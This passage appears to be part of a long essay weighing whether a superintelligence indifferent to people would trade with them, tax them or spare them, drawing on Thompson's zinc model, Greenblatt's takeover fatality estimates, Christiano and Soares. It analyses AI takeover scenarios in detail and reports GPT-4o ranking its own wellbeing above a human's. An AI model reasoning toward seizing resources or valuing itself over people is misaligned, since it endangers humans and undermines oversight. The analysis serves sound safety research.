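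The AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person uses to make one. If the person has a million joules a day, enough for 100 videos, buying them all at two hamburgers each would save the AI 1,000 joules, while taking the energy would give it a million. If the only penalty for a failed theft were losing that day's trade, the AI would gain on average by attempting theft whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand. It would trade if it expected theft to fail or to bring heavy punishment, but then the person's safety would depend on those defences and the threat of punishment.

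Yudkowsky makes the same point about the colonisation of America in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Europeans bought furs from them for centuries and also took their land.

### When the work does not pay for the worker

Trade can fail to protect people even if nobody steals from them, because their work may earn less than it costs to keep them alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul ten ton-miles and the horse only five. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough every day should therefore have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor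 to haul another ten ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse.

Horses had survived earlier machines. Between 1830 and 1833, competition from the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, partly because goods and passengers had to be carried to and from stations. The petrol engine, however, could eventually replace horses in almost every job. The number of working horses in England fell from a peak of 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924, according to a passage reproduced with *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. All these horses could have kept working at a low enough wage, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

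*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the same change on American farms. The number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and fewer than three million draught animals remained by 1960. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year. Horses and hay both became cheaper as tractors spread, which slowed the change but didn't stop it. The number of animals fell mostly because breeders produced fewer foals. Farmers didn't kill most of the unwanted animals, at least at first. In 1940, only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and related animals, but people kept almost all of them for recreation.

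A rough calculation shows how the same problem could arise for people. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops rarely store more than about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding one person usually takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20% efficient could turn that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for one or two advanced AI chips. A machine whose only goal was output would use the land to feed a person only if that person's work added more to output than the electricity would.

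AI could harm people through ordinary buying and selling. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Noah Smith, who is optimistic about jobs but allows that AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. People who owned land or power stations could live on what the machines paid for them, as long as the machines respected their property, but people with only their labour to sell could not. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not settle how the two sides share the gains from trade. A buyer who cared only about the result would never pay a worker more than a machine would cost for the same job.

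Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to think people will do better with AI than horses did with engines. Engines outperformed horses by a similar margin at every job, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some jobs than at others, so there is more to gain from dividing the work. People can also use new technology to become more productive, but horses couldn't operate the tractors that replaced them. Finally, people own the AI systems and will spend much of the income on things that other people make, such as restaurant service and handmade goods.

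The last reason fails for a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would not value handmade furniture unless its goals included it. The argument from technology depends on how fast machines improve. In a discussion of the horse essay, its author sketches a model in which people and robots compete for the same equipment. Under a conventional assumption about the importance of equipment, wages grow at roughly 1.5*h* − 0.5*r*, where *h* is the growth rate of human productivity and *r* is that of robot productivity. With *h* at 2% a year and *r* at 10%, wages would fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. Real economies are more complicated, but the model shows how wages could fall even as technology made people more productive.

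### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is not because ants are useless. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects, look for smoke inside walls or carry glue to small cracks. People cannot get most of these services by force, since all they can take from ants is their lives, some soil and a few crumbs.

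Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Even if they charged $5, they could probably sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner would. People don't hire ants because they have no way to tell them what to do or promise them payment. Even a very simple agreement would help both sides. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen at once, people would not have to poison them.

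Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails in the respect that matters most, because an AI could talk to people. She argues that the two sides would need only a few shared ideas to make useful deals, even if a superintelligence had thoughts no human could follow. She concedes that people might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to people.

That concession is serious because if people could build ant-sized robots that cleaned pipes for less than the price of the sugar, they would have no reason to hire ants, even if the ants could speak well. A superintelligence that could build a better worker for every human job would not need to trade with people or enslave them. A commenter in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this argument, saying that such a machine could force people to work but probably would not care enough about their output to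 bother. People would also seem very slow to answer, as the captors would to Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner.

People could still offer to move out of the way, which takes no skill, but the machine would not pay them more than it would cost to remove them by force. They could sell their thinking at a better price, but thinking may soon be plentiful. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace (2026) calls AI the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and was therefore expensive and slow to expand.

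### Partnerships between unequal species

Some very unequal species help each other without being able to bargain, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Leafcutter ants feed pieces of leaf to a fungus, which grows nutritious swellings that the ants eat. If one kind of leaf poisons the fungus, the ants apparently detect a chemical signal from the fungus and stop collecting that kind. Other ants protect aphids from predators, carry them to new plants, and feed on the sugary liquid they produce. People keep honeybees to pollinate crops, although they could easily kill the bees.

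These cases show that a stronger partner can have a lasting reason to protect a weaker one, even if it is vastly more capable and there is no affection or agreement between them. A superintelligence that needed something only people could provide would have the same kind of reason to protect them.

But ants can't make the aphids' liquid themselves or develop a better source of it, whereas people often find substitutes for the things they depend on. Diabetics once relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, but most insulin now comes from genetically modified microbes. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than people at finding substitutes, so its partnerships with people might be less durable than those between ants and aphids.

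The weaker partner can also become dependent. The fungi that leafcutter ants grow no longer produce spores, so they rely on the ants to spread them. In a looser arrangement, wolves in Ethiopia hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, although they would be easy prey. The monkeys can drive away a wolf that attacks them, so it could lose the chance to hunt there. People would be in a position similar to the monkeys' only if they could withhold something the machine needed.

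### A model of a selfish superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, models what people could withhold from a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine needs zinc, which people own, and can buy it or steal it. Thompson considers four cases, in which people have different ways of defending themselves.

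**People can punish theft.** They might fine the machine or limit its electricity. Punishing it also harms them, so they will do it only if letting the machine keep the zinc would harm them more. If it would, the machine expects to be punished and buys the zinc; otherwise it steals it. People do well in this case if their threats are believable, but for that they must still be able to overpower the machine.

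**The machine has rivals.** It is too strong to punish, but people can flee to territory controlled by another superintelligence. The machine can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gains by stealing everything once, *T* what it gains each year by skimming, and *s* what it gains each year after people have fled. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a gain next year is worth δ times as much to it as the same gain now. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The machine therefore skims if

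δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, δ has to be at least two-thirds. People lose some of their zinc every year but keep enough to make staying worthwhile. This works only if they can move to a rival that takes less and does not collude with the first machine.

**If the machine has no rivals**, people can no longer flee, but they have little reason to produce more if the machine takes everything. The same inequality applies, except that *s* is now what the machine can take each year from people who have given up producing much. A patient machine will tax people but leave them enough to keep working, like a dictator who gets richer when the country does. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could make backups of itself and survive for a very long time. He warns that designing AI to care only about the near future could therefore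 make a powerful system more predatory.

Being taxed by such a machine could still be terrible. Thompson accepts that it might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that this increased their output.

**The machine has only one chance to take from people.** It can't tax people later, so it has no reason to hold back and will steal any surplus it finds. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. If the machine then wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson adapts this idea from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If trading is worth *E* to the machine and ignoring people is worth *I*, it will pay in advance when its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least *I*/*E*. Otherwise it ignores them, and they remain at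 subsistence. In Thompson's ranking of outcomes, people whom the machine pays in advance do better than people it taxes, although he describes people's welfare as getting worse from case to case.

The encouraging result for a machine without rivals depends on *T* being larger than *s*, which means that people who keep part of their output must be worth more to the machine each year than what it would have after robbing them. That is plausible if the machine takes only zinc. But if it also took the mines and ran them with robots, *s* might be 5 instead of 1. The condition would then be 5δ ≥ 6, which is impossible because δ is less than 1, so even a very patient machine would gain more by robbing people.

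Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even a machine that was better than people at mining might prefer to use its computing power for something harder, such as interstellar engineering. But it could build simple robots to do the mining without using its best processors, and the robots, unlike people, would not need farmland.

The plan to produce only for subsistence has a similar weakness. People can refuse to mine zinc, but they still need somewhere to live, and the machine can take their land, water or sunlight without their cooperation. Thompson assumes that the machine gains more by ignoring people who have little zinc than by robbing them. That may be true if it wants only their zinc, but not if it also wants their land.

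Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the machine and the machine is impatient. But if people's output is worth less than the resources they use, even a patient machine has no selfish reason to spare them. Thompson briefly discusses a machine that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they might pay it to cause less pollution or other damage. However, a self-sufficient machine might not want anything they could offer. One comment quoted in *Comparative Advantage and AI* suggests that people with no leverage might be offered only a painless death in return for not fighting back.

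### How long people would stay useful

People are most useful to machines while the machines still depend on human industry for chips, electricity and repairs. The history of the tractor suggests that such a period can last for decades. According to Olmstead and Rhode's figures, about four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still had horses or mules in 1940, and about a third still did in 1954. Early tractors were good at ploughing but could not weed between rows of growing crops, and their steel wheels made them poor at hauling. Lighter general-purpose models and rubber tyres gradually let tractors do these jobs too. A superintelligence might improve its robots much faster, though permits and construction times could slow it down.

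During this period, a machine that harmed the people it relied on would also harm itself. People could use this to negotiate, but an agreement would last only as long as they could enforce it or the machine still gained from keeping it. Thompson's model keeps *T* the same every year. If robots kept improving, the machine would eventually be able to get more than *T* without people. A machine that foresaw this might treat people well for years while it built replacements for them.

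## Whether slight concern, curiosity or caution would lead it to spare people

Once a superintelligence had robots that did every job better than people, it would gain nothing by hiring people or trading with them. It might still have another reason to spare them, and even a weak one could be enough, because sparing them would take so little of its resources. Yudkowsky estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of them.

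The machine might spare people because it cares about them slightly, finds them interesting, or fears that a more powerful mind would punish it for killing them. Strict indifference rules out only the first of these reasons, since an indifferent machine could still want to study people or avoid punishment.

### How little concern might be enough

In the exchange under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano told Soares that their real disagreement was about whether an AI would have slight concern for people, which could outweigh the tiny gain from killing them. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay a machine civilisation by roughly a month, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually reach. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting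 gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano also thinks a trained machine would probably have many small, messy preferences rather than one neat goal, and that some of them could easily be about the civilisation that built it and talked to it. He could imagine someone arguing that the chance of slight concern is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

He nevertheless puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He worries mainly about wars between machines, but small preferences can also give a machine reason not to spare people. It might want Earth in particular for a giant data centre, be in too much of a hurry to wait a month, or dislike humans.

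Soares thinks that making a machine care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, if that care has to last as the machine thinks more and becomes more capable. In his view, the hard part is getting it to care about the right thing, and that is no easier if it only has to care a little.

Christiano's examples from human life are a partial answer. Nobody designed people to care about whales or fictional characters, yet many do. The examples show that minds can acquire small concerns by accident, but not how often this happens, because they all come from one species, whose ancestors depended on each other to survive. An AI trained on human writing seems more likely to acquire such concerns than a mind with no connection to people, though it might acquire human dislikes too.

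### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the death toll of an AI takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

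Most of his reasoning concerns industrial expansion, which he agrees would kill everyone if the machines had no reason to prevent it. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and suffices. He raises this estimate because the machines might have a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of their resources, or might not want to expand quickly.

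| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's overall figure. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people who die across all cases is around half.

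Greenblatt gives several reasons why a small motive might not save people. A machine might value the present so highly that a month's delay to spare them mattered more to it than a millionth of everything it could ever have. Rivalry between machines, which also worries Christiano, could mean that a machine would lose too much by any delay. Or a machine might never get round to sparing them. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that are unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. Most people would rather not step on snails, but few check the pavement for them. He thinks machines running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this.

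A small motive would also do little to protect people during the takeover. If killing them raised the machine's chance of winning by even one in a thousand, that would be worth far more to it than the billionth of its resources it might give up to spare them afterwards.

A reader who accepted the outline of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that the machines would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%, including any payment by outsiders. With that estimate, the chance in Greenblatt's calculation that a small motive exists and is sufficient falls from about 70% to about 10%. The reader argued that a takeover is evidence about the machines' goals, because machines that engineers had managed to make care about people in the intended way would probably not have seized power. This is a good reason to doubt that such machines would care strongly about people, but a weaker reason to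 doubt that they would care slightly. A machine could care a little about people and still take over because it cared much more about something else.

### What slight concern might preserve

To illustrate slight concern, the same reader imagined a machine that assigns −1 point to killing a person, +10 to letting humans use a star and +1,000 to using the star itself. Killing all eight billion people would be as bad for this machine as losing eight million stars, so it would give up a great deal to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star, because it would lose 990 points for each one. People would get only what they needed to stay alive, and perhaps to be content.

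People who were spared might still lose the planet. Greenblatt says a machine with only a slight motive to spare them could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machines' resources, and that running people as software might take only a trillionth. A machine that cared only about the number of survivors would therefore run them as software. Greenblatt counts being run as software as death for anyone who would object to it after thinking it over.

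Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version, which he calls a facsimile, and he doesn't count that as letting people live. He compares this to humans deciding to preserve nature but redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. While a machine is weak, real people may be the only things that satisfy its slight concern, but once it can make whatever it likes, it may find something that satisfies the concern better. Similarly, people who liked some things about wolves eventually bred pugs from their descendants, while other people exterminated wild wolves across much of Europe.

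*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a parable to describe an extreme case. An AI burns every human for fuel, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are extremely complicated, but nobody is there to enjoy them, and the AI has no feelings.

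Christiano has replied that people who care about animals such as cows care a little about whether the actual animals get what they want, not just about having things of that shape around. A machine with this kind of concern for existing creatures would have no reason to replace people with something else. Soares answers that the idea is too vague and that many ways of making it precise would turn out badly for people. For example, a machine that satisfied every request would give an addict unlimited heroin. To avoid this, a machine would have to distinguish what people ask for from what they would want on reflection, and a slight error could leave them alive in a world they hated.

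### Curiosity

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it as curious as possible. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", in the same way that Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which would mean deciding whose morality to use.

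In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He wrote that a curious machine might find human suffering as interesting as happiness, and might make half of humanity miserable as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. He noted that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, but once they knew the result they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

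A curious machine would also rarely need to study everyone. To find out what share of people have some trait to within one percentage point, a researcher needs a random sample of about 10,000 of the world's eight billion people. Studying rare traits or the workings of whole societies would take more. Even so, each additional person would usually teach the machine less than the one before, while using about as much land and energy. Alexander suggests that a machine might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then study simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because healthy, free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths.

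Musk's idea works better if the machine is curious about what people will do when nobody interferes with them. Naturalists who want to know how gorillas behave in the wild have to leave them there, and a society left alone can produce things that no experimenter would think of. But the machine would also have to prefer one long observation of real people to millions of simulated histories, and to keep watching through wars and famines without helping or losing interest.

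Engineers might not be able to give an AI even the kind of curiosity they intend. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI whenever it does something curious, until it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. The AI might have learned to want complete knowledge of every object in the solar system, which would be easy to get if it destroyed the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters.

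The AI might instead measure how interesting something is by its complexity, meaning how long a description it needs. By that standard, random noise is more interesting than people. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

### Caution about more powerful minds

A machine that cared nothing for people might still spare them in case it ever had to deal with a more powerful mind. Vinge reported in 1993 that I. J. Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the idea was wonderful but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because the benefit of following it was so hard to explain.

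*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, a 2026 paper by Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town, suggests that a superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that its own successor would treat it well in turn, and so on for each later successor. Van Belle calls this principle "recurprocity".

However, this rule gives a selfish machine no reason to be kind if the line of machines has a known end. The last machine will never have a superior, so it gains nothing by being kind. The machine before it can therefore expect no kindness, whatever it does, and has no reason to be kind either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier machine, back to the first, which has to decide what to do with humans. The rule can survive if no machine is ever sure that it is the last. But a machine that designs its own successor can protect itself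 more directly by building one that wants to look after it.

Under Yudkowsky's Mortal/Singularity Compact, from his 1998 list, each superintelligence gives a quintillionth (10⁻¹⁸) of its capacity to the species that created it. The share is that size because one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it creates its own, and would presumably hold back if they had behaved badly. A quintillionth of the Sun's output is only about 380 megawatts, or a twentieth of a watt per person. The machine would need the output of roughly 2,000 stars like the Sun for that share to power eight billion human bodies.

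In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that some powerful minds probably exist already. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, beings running our world as a simulation, or gods. Its members may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. They could influence even places they can't reach, because minds there might work out what the host wants and expect to benefit by cooperating. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out these norms.

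Bostrom offers this mainly as a reason for people to build a superintelligence that would be a good "cosmic citizen", and he doesn't argue that the host would protect humanity. He warns that it may be objectionable to care only about humans or to insist that human norms prevail. The host might favour sparing weaker species, but it might equally favour using their resources for something else. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow prudent reasons for obeying cosmic norms, but says they may need moral motivation to follow the moral reasons. Some of the prudent reasons might also disappear as a civilisation learns more, because they may depend on its uncertainty.

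Christiano described a more specific bargain, in which humans somewhere survive, become powerful and run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers. The humans reward the systems that behave kindly. A machine that had really won could not tell that it wasn't in such a test. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was in one, and that passing would earn it a hundred-thousandth of what it could otherwise get. On average, sparing people would gain it a hundred-millionth, ten times as much as a billionth of its resources. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which defends this kind of argument, Rolf Nelson suggested the idea on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

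Soares argues against relying on such bargains because someone would still have to compensate the machine, and a rich civilisation could spend its resources on countless things other than the survival of one species. Greenblatt's sceptical reader adds that if few versions of humanity survive, the survivors will have little to offer. Another civilisation might instead reward machines for killing their makers, so the machine would have to decide which test was more likely. Greenblatt thinks even a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough if they spent a reasonable share of their resources on this, though the machine would have to care about such deals.

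The machine could also keep its side of a bargain without leaving people alive on Earth. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would store scans of human brains and later sell them to aliens. He counts that as killing people, even if the aliens revive them. He is not highly confident that humanity would get nothing, and says it might have a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

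### Whether greater intelligence brings moral concern

These bargains would be unnecessary if a machine became more moral as it became more intelligent. The philosopher Leonard Dung examined two arguments for this in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). One is that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other, so a machine far more intelligent than people must also be far better at moral reasoning. Dung replies that this misunderstands the orthogonality thesis, which is about a machine's goals, not its abilities. A fraudster, for example, may understand very well what victims will consider fair and use that to deceive them.

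The other argument combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, with internalism, the view that judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. If both are true, the argument goes, a superintelligence would discover the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. Dung thinks this misreads what internalism implies. Internalism allows the motivation to be weak, and people who believe that eating meat is wrong often eat it anyway. It also applies only to minds that make moral judgements, and a machine could predict every moral judgement an ideal person would make without making any itself.

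If internalism were true and the machine made moral judgements, it might have the sort of slight motive that Christiano has in mind. Even a weak moral motive could outweigh its interest in keeping a billionth of its resources. But moral truth might not favour people as they now live, and a machine moved by it might decide that other minds deserved those resources more.

Van Belle is also doubtful. He proposes eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and rates his confidence in each. He has low confidence that morality grows with sentience, partly because power corrupts and partly because a machine might become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He has high confidence in a precautionary principle, under which the machine would protect beings that might be able to suffer, and in an insurance principle, under which it would preserve older species in case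 they had something it could not replace. But he is equally confident that it would give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species than to its own kind. He also doubts that it would feel any special duty to humans for having created it. Van Belle says there is no empirical evidence for any of these principles, and offers the ratings as a starting point for debate.

### What present models seem to value

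Researchers can at least test whether existing AI systems are indifferent to people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly showed language models two outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

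P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If A's average is higher by one unit of the combined spread, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

Arbitrary answers would often be contradictory, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer such contradictions in larger models, and a single set of scores explained those models' answers better. They also used the scores to calculate exchange rates between lives. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o made one Japanese life worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

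GPT-4o's answers suggest concern for people rather than indifference, though the concern is uneven in a way its makers presumably did not intend. A strictly indifferent model would have no preference about how many people died unless their deaths affected something else. But the experiment made the model choose one of the two outcomes, so even a model that valued all lives equally would have had to pick, and small biases from its training data could then look like firm convictions.

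Experiments on how language models value animals are closer to the ant comparison, because they test how a mind treats creatures less capable than people. *Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues, tested models on 1,003 statements about animals and on questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The models reliably recognised statements that discriminated by species but rarely condemned them. On the questionnaires, they expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people do, yet were more likely than people to save one human rather than several animals. In longer texts, they often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to excuse harming other animals.

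Further questions separated the effect of species from that of mental capacity. The models showed no preference between a human and an animal with equal capacities, and tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models rank beings by mental capacity rather than by species.

That rule would be uncomfortable for people if the most capable minds were machines. A superintelligence that followed it would put itself and its copies above humans for the same reason that the models put humans above pigs. It might still give people some weight, and even a little could be enough for it to spare them. But people also give pigs some weight and still eat over a billion of them a year.

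It is unclear how much these answers reveal about a model's goals. One reply under Soares's post argued that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is little evidence that it cares. Companies also train models to give considerate answers, so the tests partly measure that training. The tests would be more informative if researchers found that the same preferences guided models' actions when nobody had asked about values, for example when a model handling a company's purchasing could choose a cheaper supplier that treated its workers badly.

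Even a system that cared about people could lose that concern as it rebuilt itself. It would have reason to pass the concern on to each new version, but it would have to know what its goals were and how to build them into a different design. If each version had a 99% chance of passing the concern on intact, the chance that it would survive a hundred rebuilds would be only about 37%.

Even a superintelligence with exactly the same preferences as today's models might choose differently, because it would have more options. A model asked whether to save a human or a pig can only pick one of them, but a superintelligence could also keep the human as software, or make something it liked better than either.

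## The argument that faster discovery would not speed up civilisation

Even a superintelligence devoted to helping people might change their lives only slowly. After someone has the idea for a new drug, people still have to make it, test it on patients for years, win a regulator's approval, pay for a factory and persuade doctors to prescribe it. If finding the idea used to take a year and a machine found it in a second, patients would get the drug only a year sooner.

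Some people defend the no-effect claim by arguing that a superintelligence would mainly speed up thinking, which is only one of many steps in most progress. They expect experiments, construction, fundraising, permission and adoption to keep their present pace. These bottlenecks would limit the whole process however fast the other steps became, so civilisation would barely accelerate. The argument doesn't depend on the superintelligence's goals, but it does assume that the superintelligence would have to wait for people to complete the slower steps.

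### From the 1998 symposium to "normal technology"

Benford made the argument briefly at the 1998 symposium. He wrote that every singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", much as friction limits how high a child on a swing can go, however long someone pushes. He expected breakdowns and power failures to interrupt any group of minds that tried to race ahead, because nothing works perfectly. He thought most people would barely notice such a group, though it would still depend on "interfacing with the rest of us" for physical power.

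The philosopher Max More argued more fully that a mind like a human one but much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own speed. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, where physical change could be much quicker.

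Hanson argued that if machines make some kinds of thinking cheaper, the world economy gets a one-time boost and then grows at the same rate as before. For example, if world output grows by 3% a year and a new technology suddenly doubles it, the world gains about 23 years of growth at once and stays that far ahead of where it would have been. Hanson added that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the chips had become harder to design.

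On the mailing list, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

More and Hanson argued against a transformation within days or months, which is a much stronger claim than that the effect would be large. Hanson allowed that if total computing power drove growth, output might double every two years, but he doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. At that rate, the economy would still be 32 times as large after a decade. His point about one-time gains also assumes that the improvement happens only once. A machine that kept improving would produce a steady series of gains, which amounts to faster growth. Hanson's observation about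 chip design is a better objection, since each gain might be harder to achieve than the one before.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made a similar case about present-day AI, first in an essay and then in a 2025 guide to that essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They describe many steps between a more capable model and any effect on society. A company has to turn the model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations or laws may have to change. For example, for nearly a year after their release, hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models, until OpenAI made it choose a model automatically. Changes that require many institutions to act together can take far longer. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not replacing it.

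Narayanan and Kapoor do not think an AI could overcome these limits by redesigning itself, because the limits are outside it. They expect AI to have profound effects, but gradually, so they are not defending the no-effect claim. They also believe that many of the limits on AI *should* be outside it, so their view is partly a recommendation. A rule that companies must test a product before selling it slows down only the companies that obey, so it would not slow down a machine that had escaped human control.

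### How much the slow steps hold back the whole

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole task when only part of it gets faster. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes *S* times faster, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The part in the outer brackets is the new total time as a fraction of the old one. Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of theory followed by eight years of experiments and building. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the theory takes less than a day, but the project still takes eight years. If nine of the ten years were theory, the same speedup would cut the project to just over a year, making it nearly ten times faster.

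| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking takes up only a fifth of the time, even an infinitely fast thinker makes little difference. But that share is easy to underestimate, because the eight years of experiments and building would include time people spent designing equipment, analysing results, writing applications and reading other people's. If five of those eight years were spent thinking, the machine could speed up seven of the ten years, and the maximum speedup would rise from 1.25 times to 3.3 times.

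Amdahl's law also describes how long one project takes, not how many projects people finish each year. If a machine proposed a hundred times as many good projects, and there were enough laboratories to run them all at once, each would still take eight years, but after that a hundred times as many would finish every year. In practice laboratories, patients and money are scarce, and Hanson's reply to Finney suggests that people already have more ideas than they can pursue. If so, a longer list of equally good ideas would be of little use. A machine could still help by picking out the few that would work, since many experiments and drug trials fail.

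### Weak links in the economy

Economists use a similar formula to work out how much an economy gains when one of its inputs becomes plentiful. Some call the scarce inputs weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber seals became brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines or computers would not have prevented.

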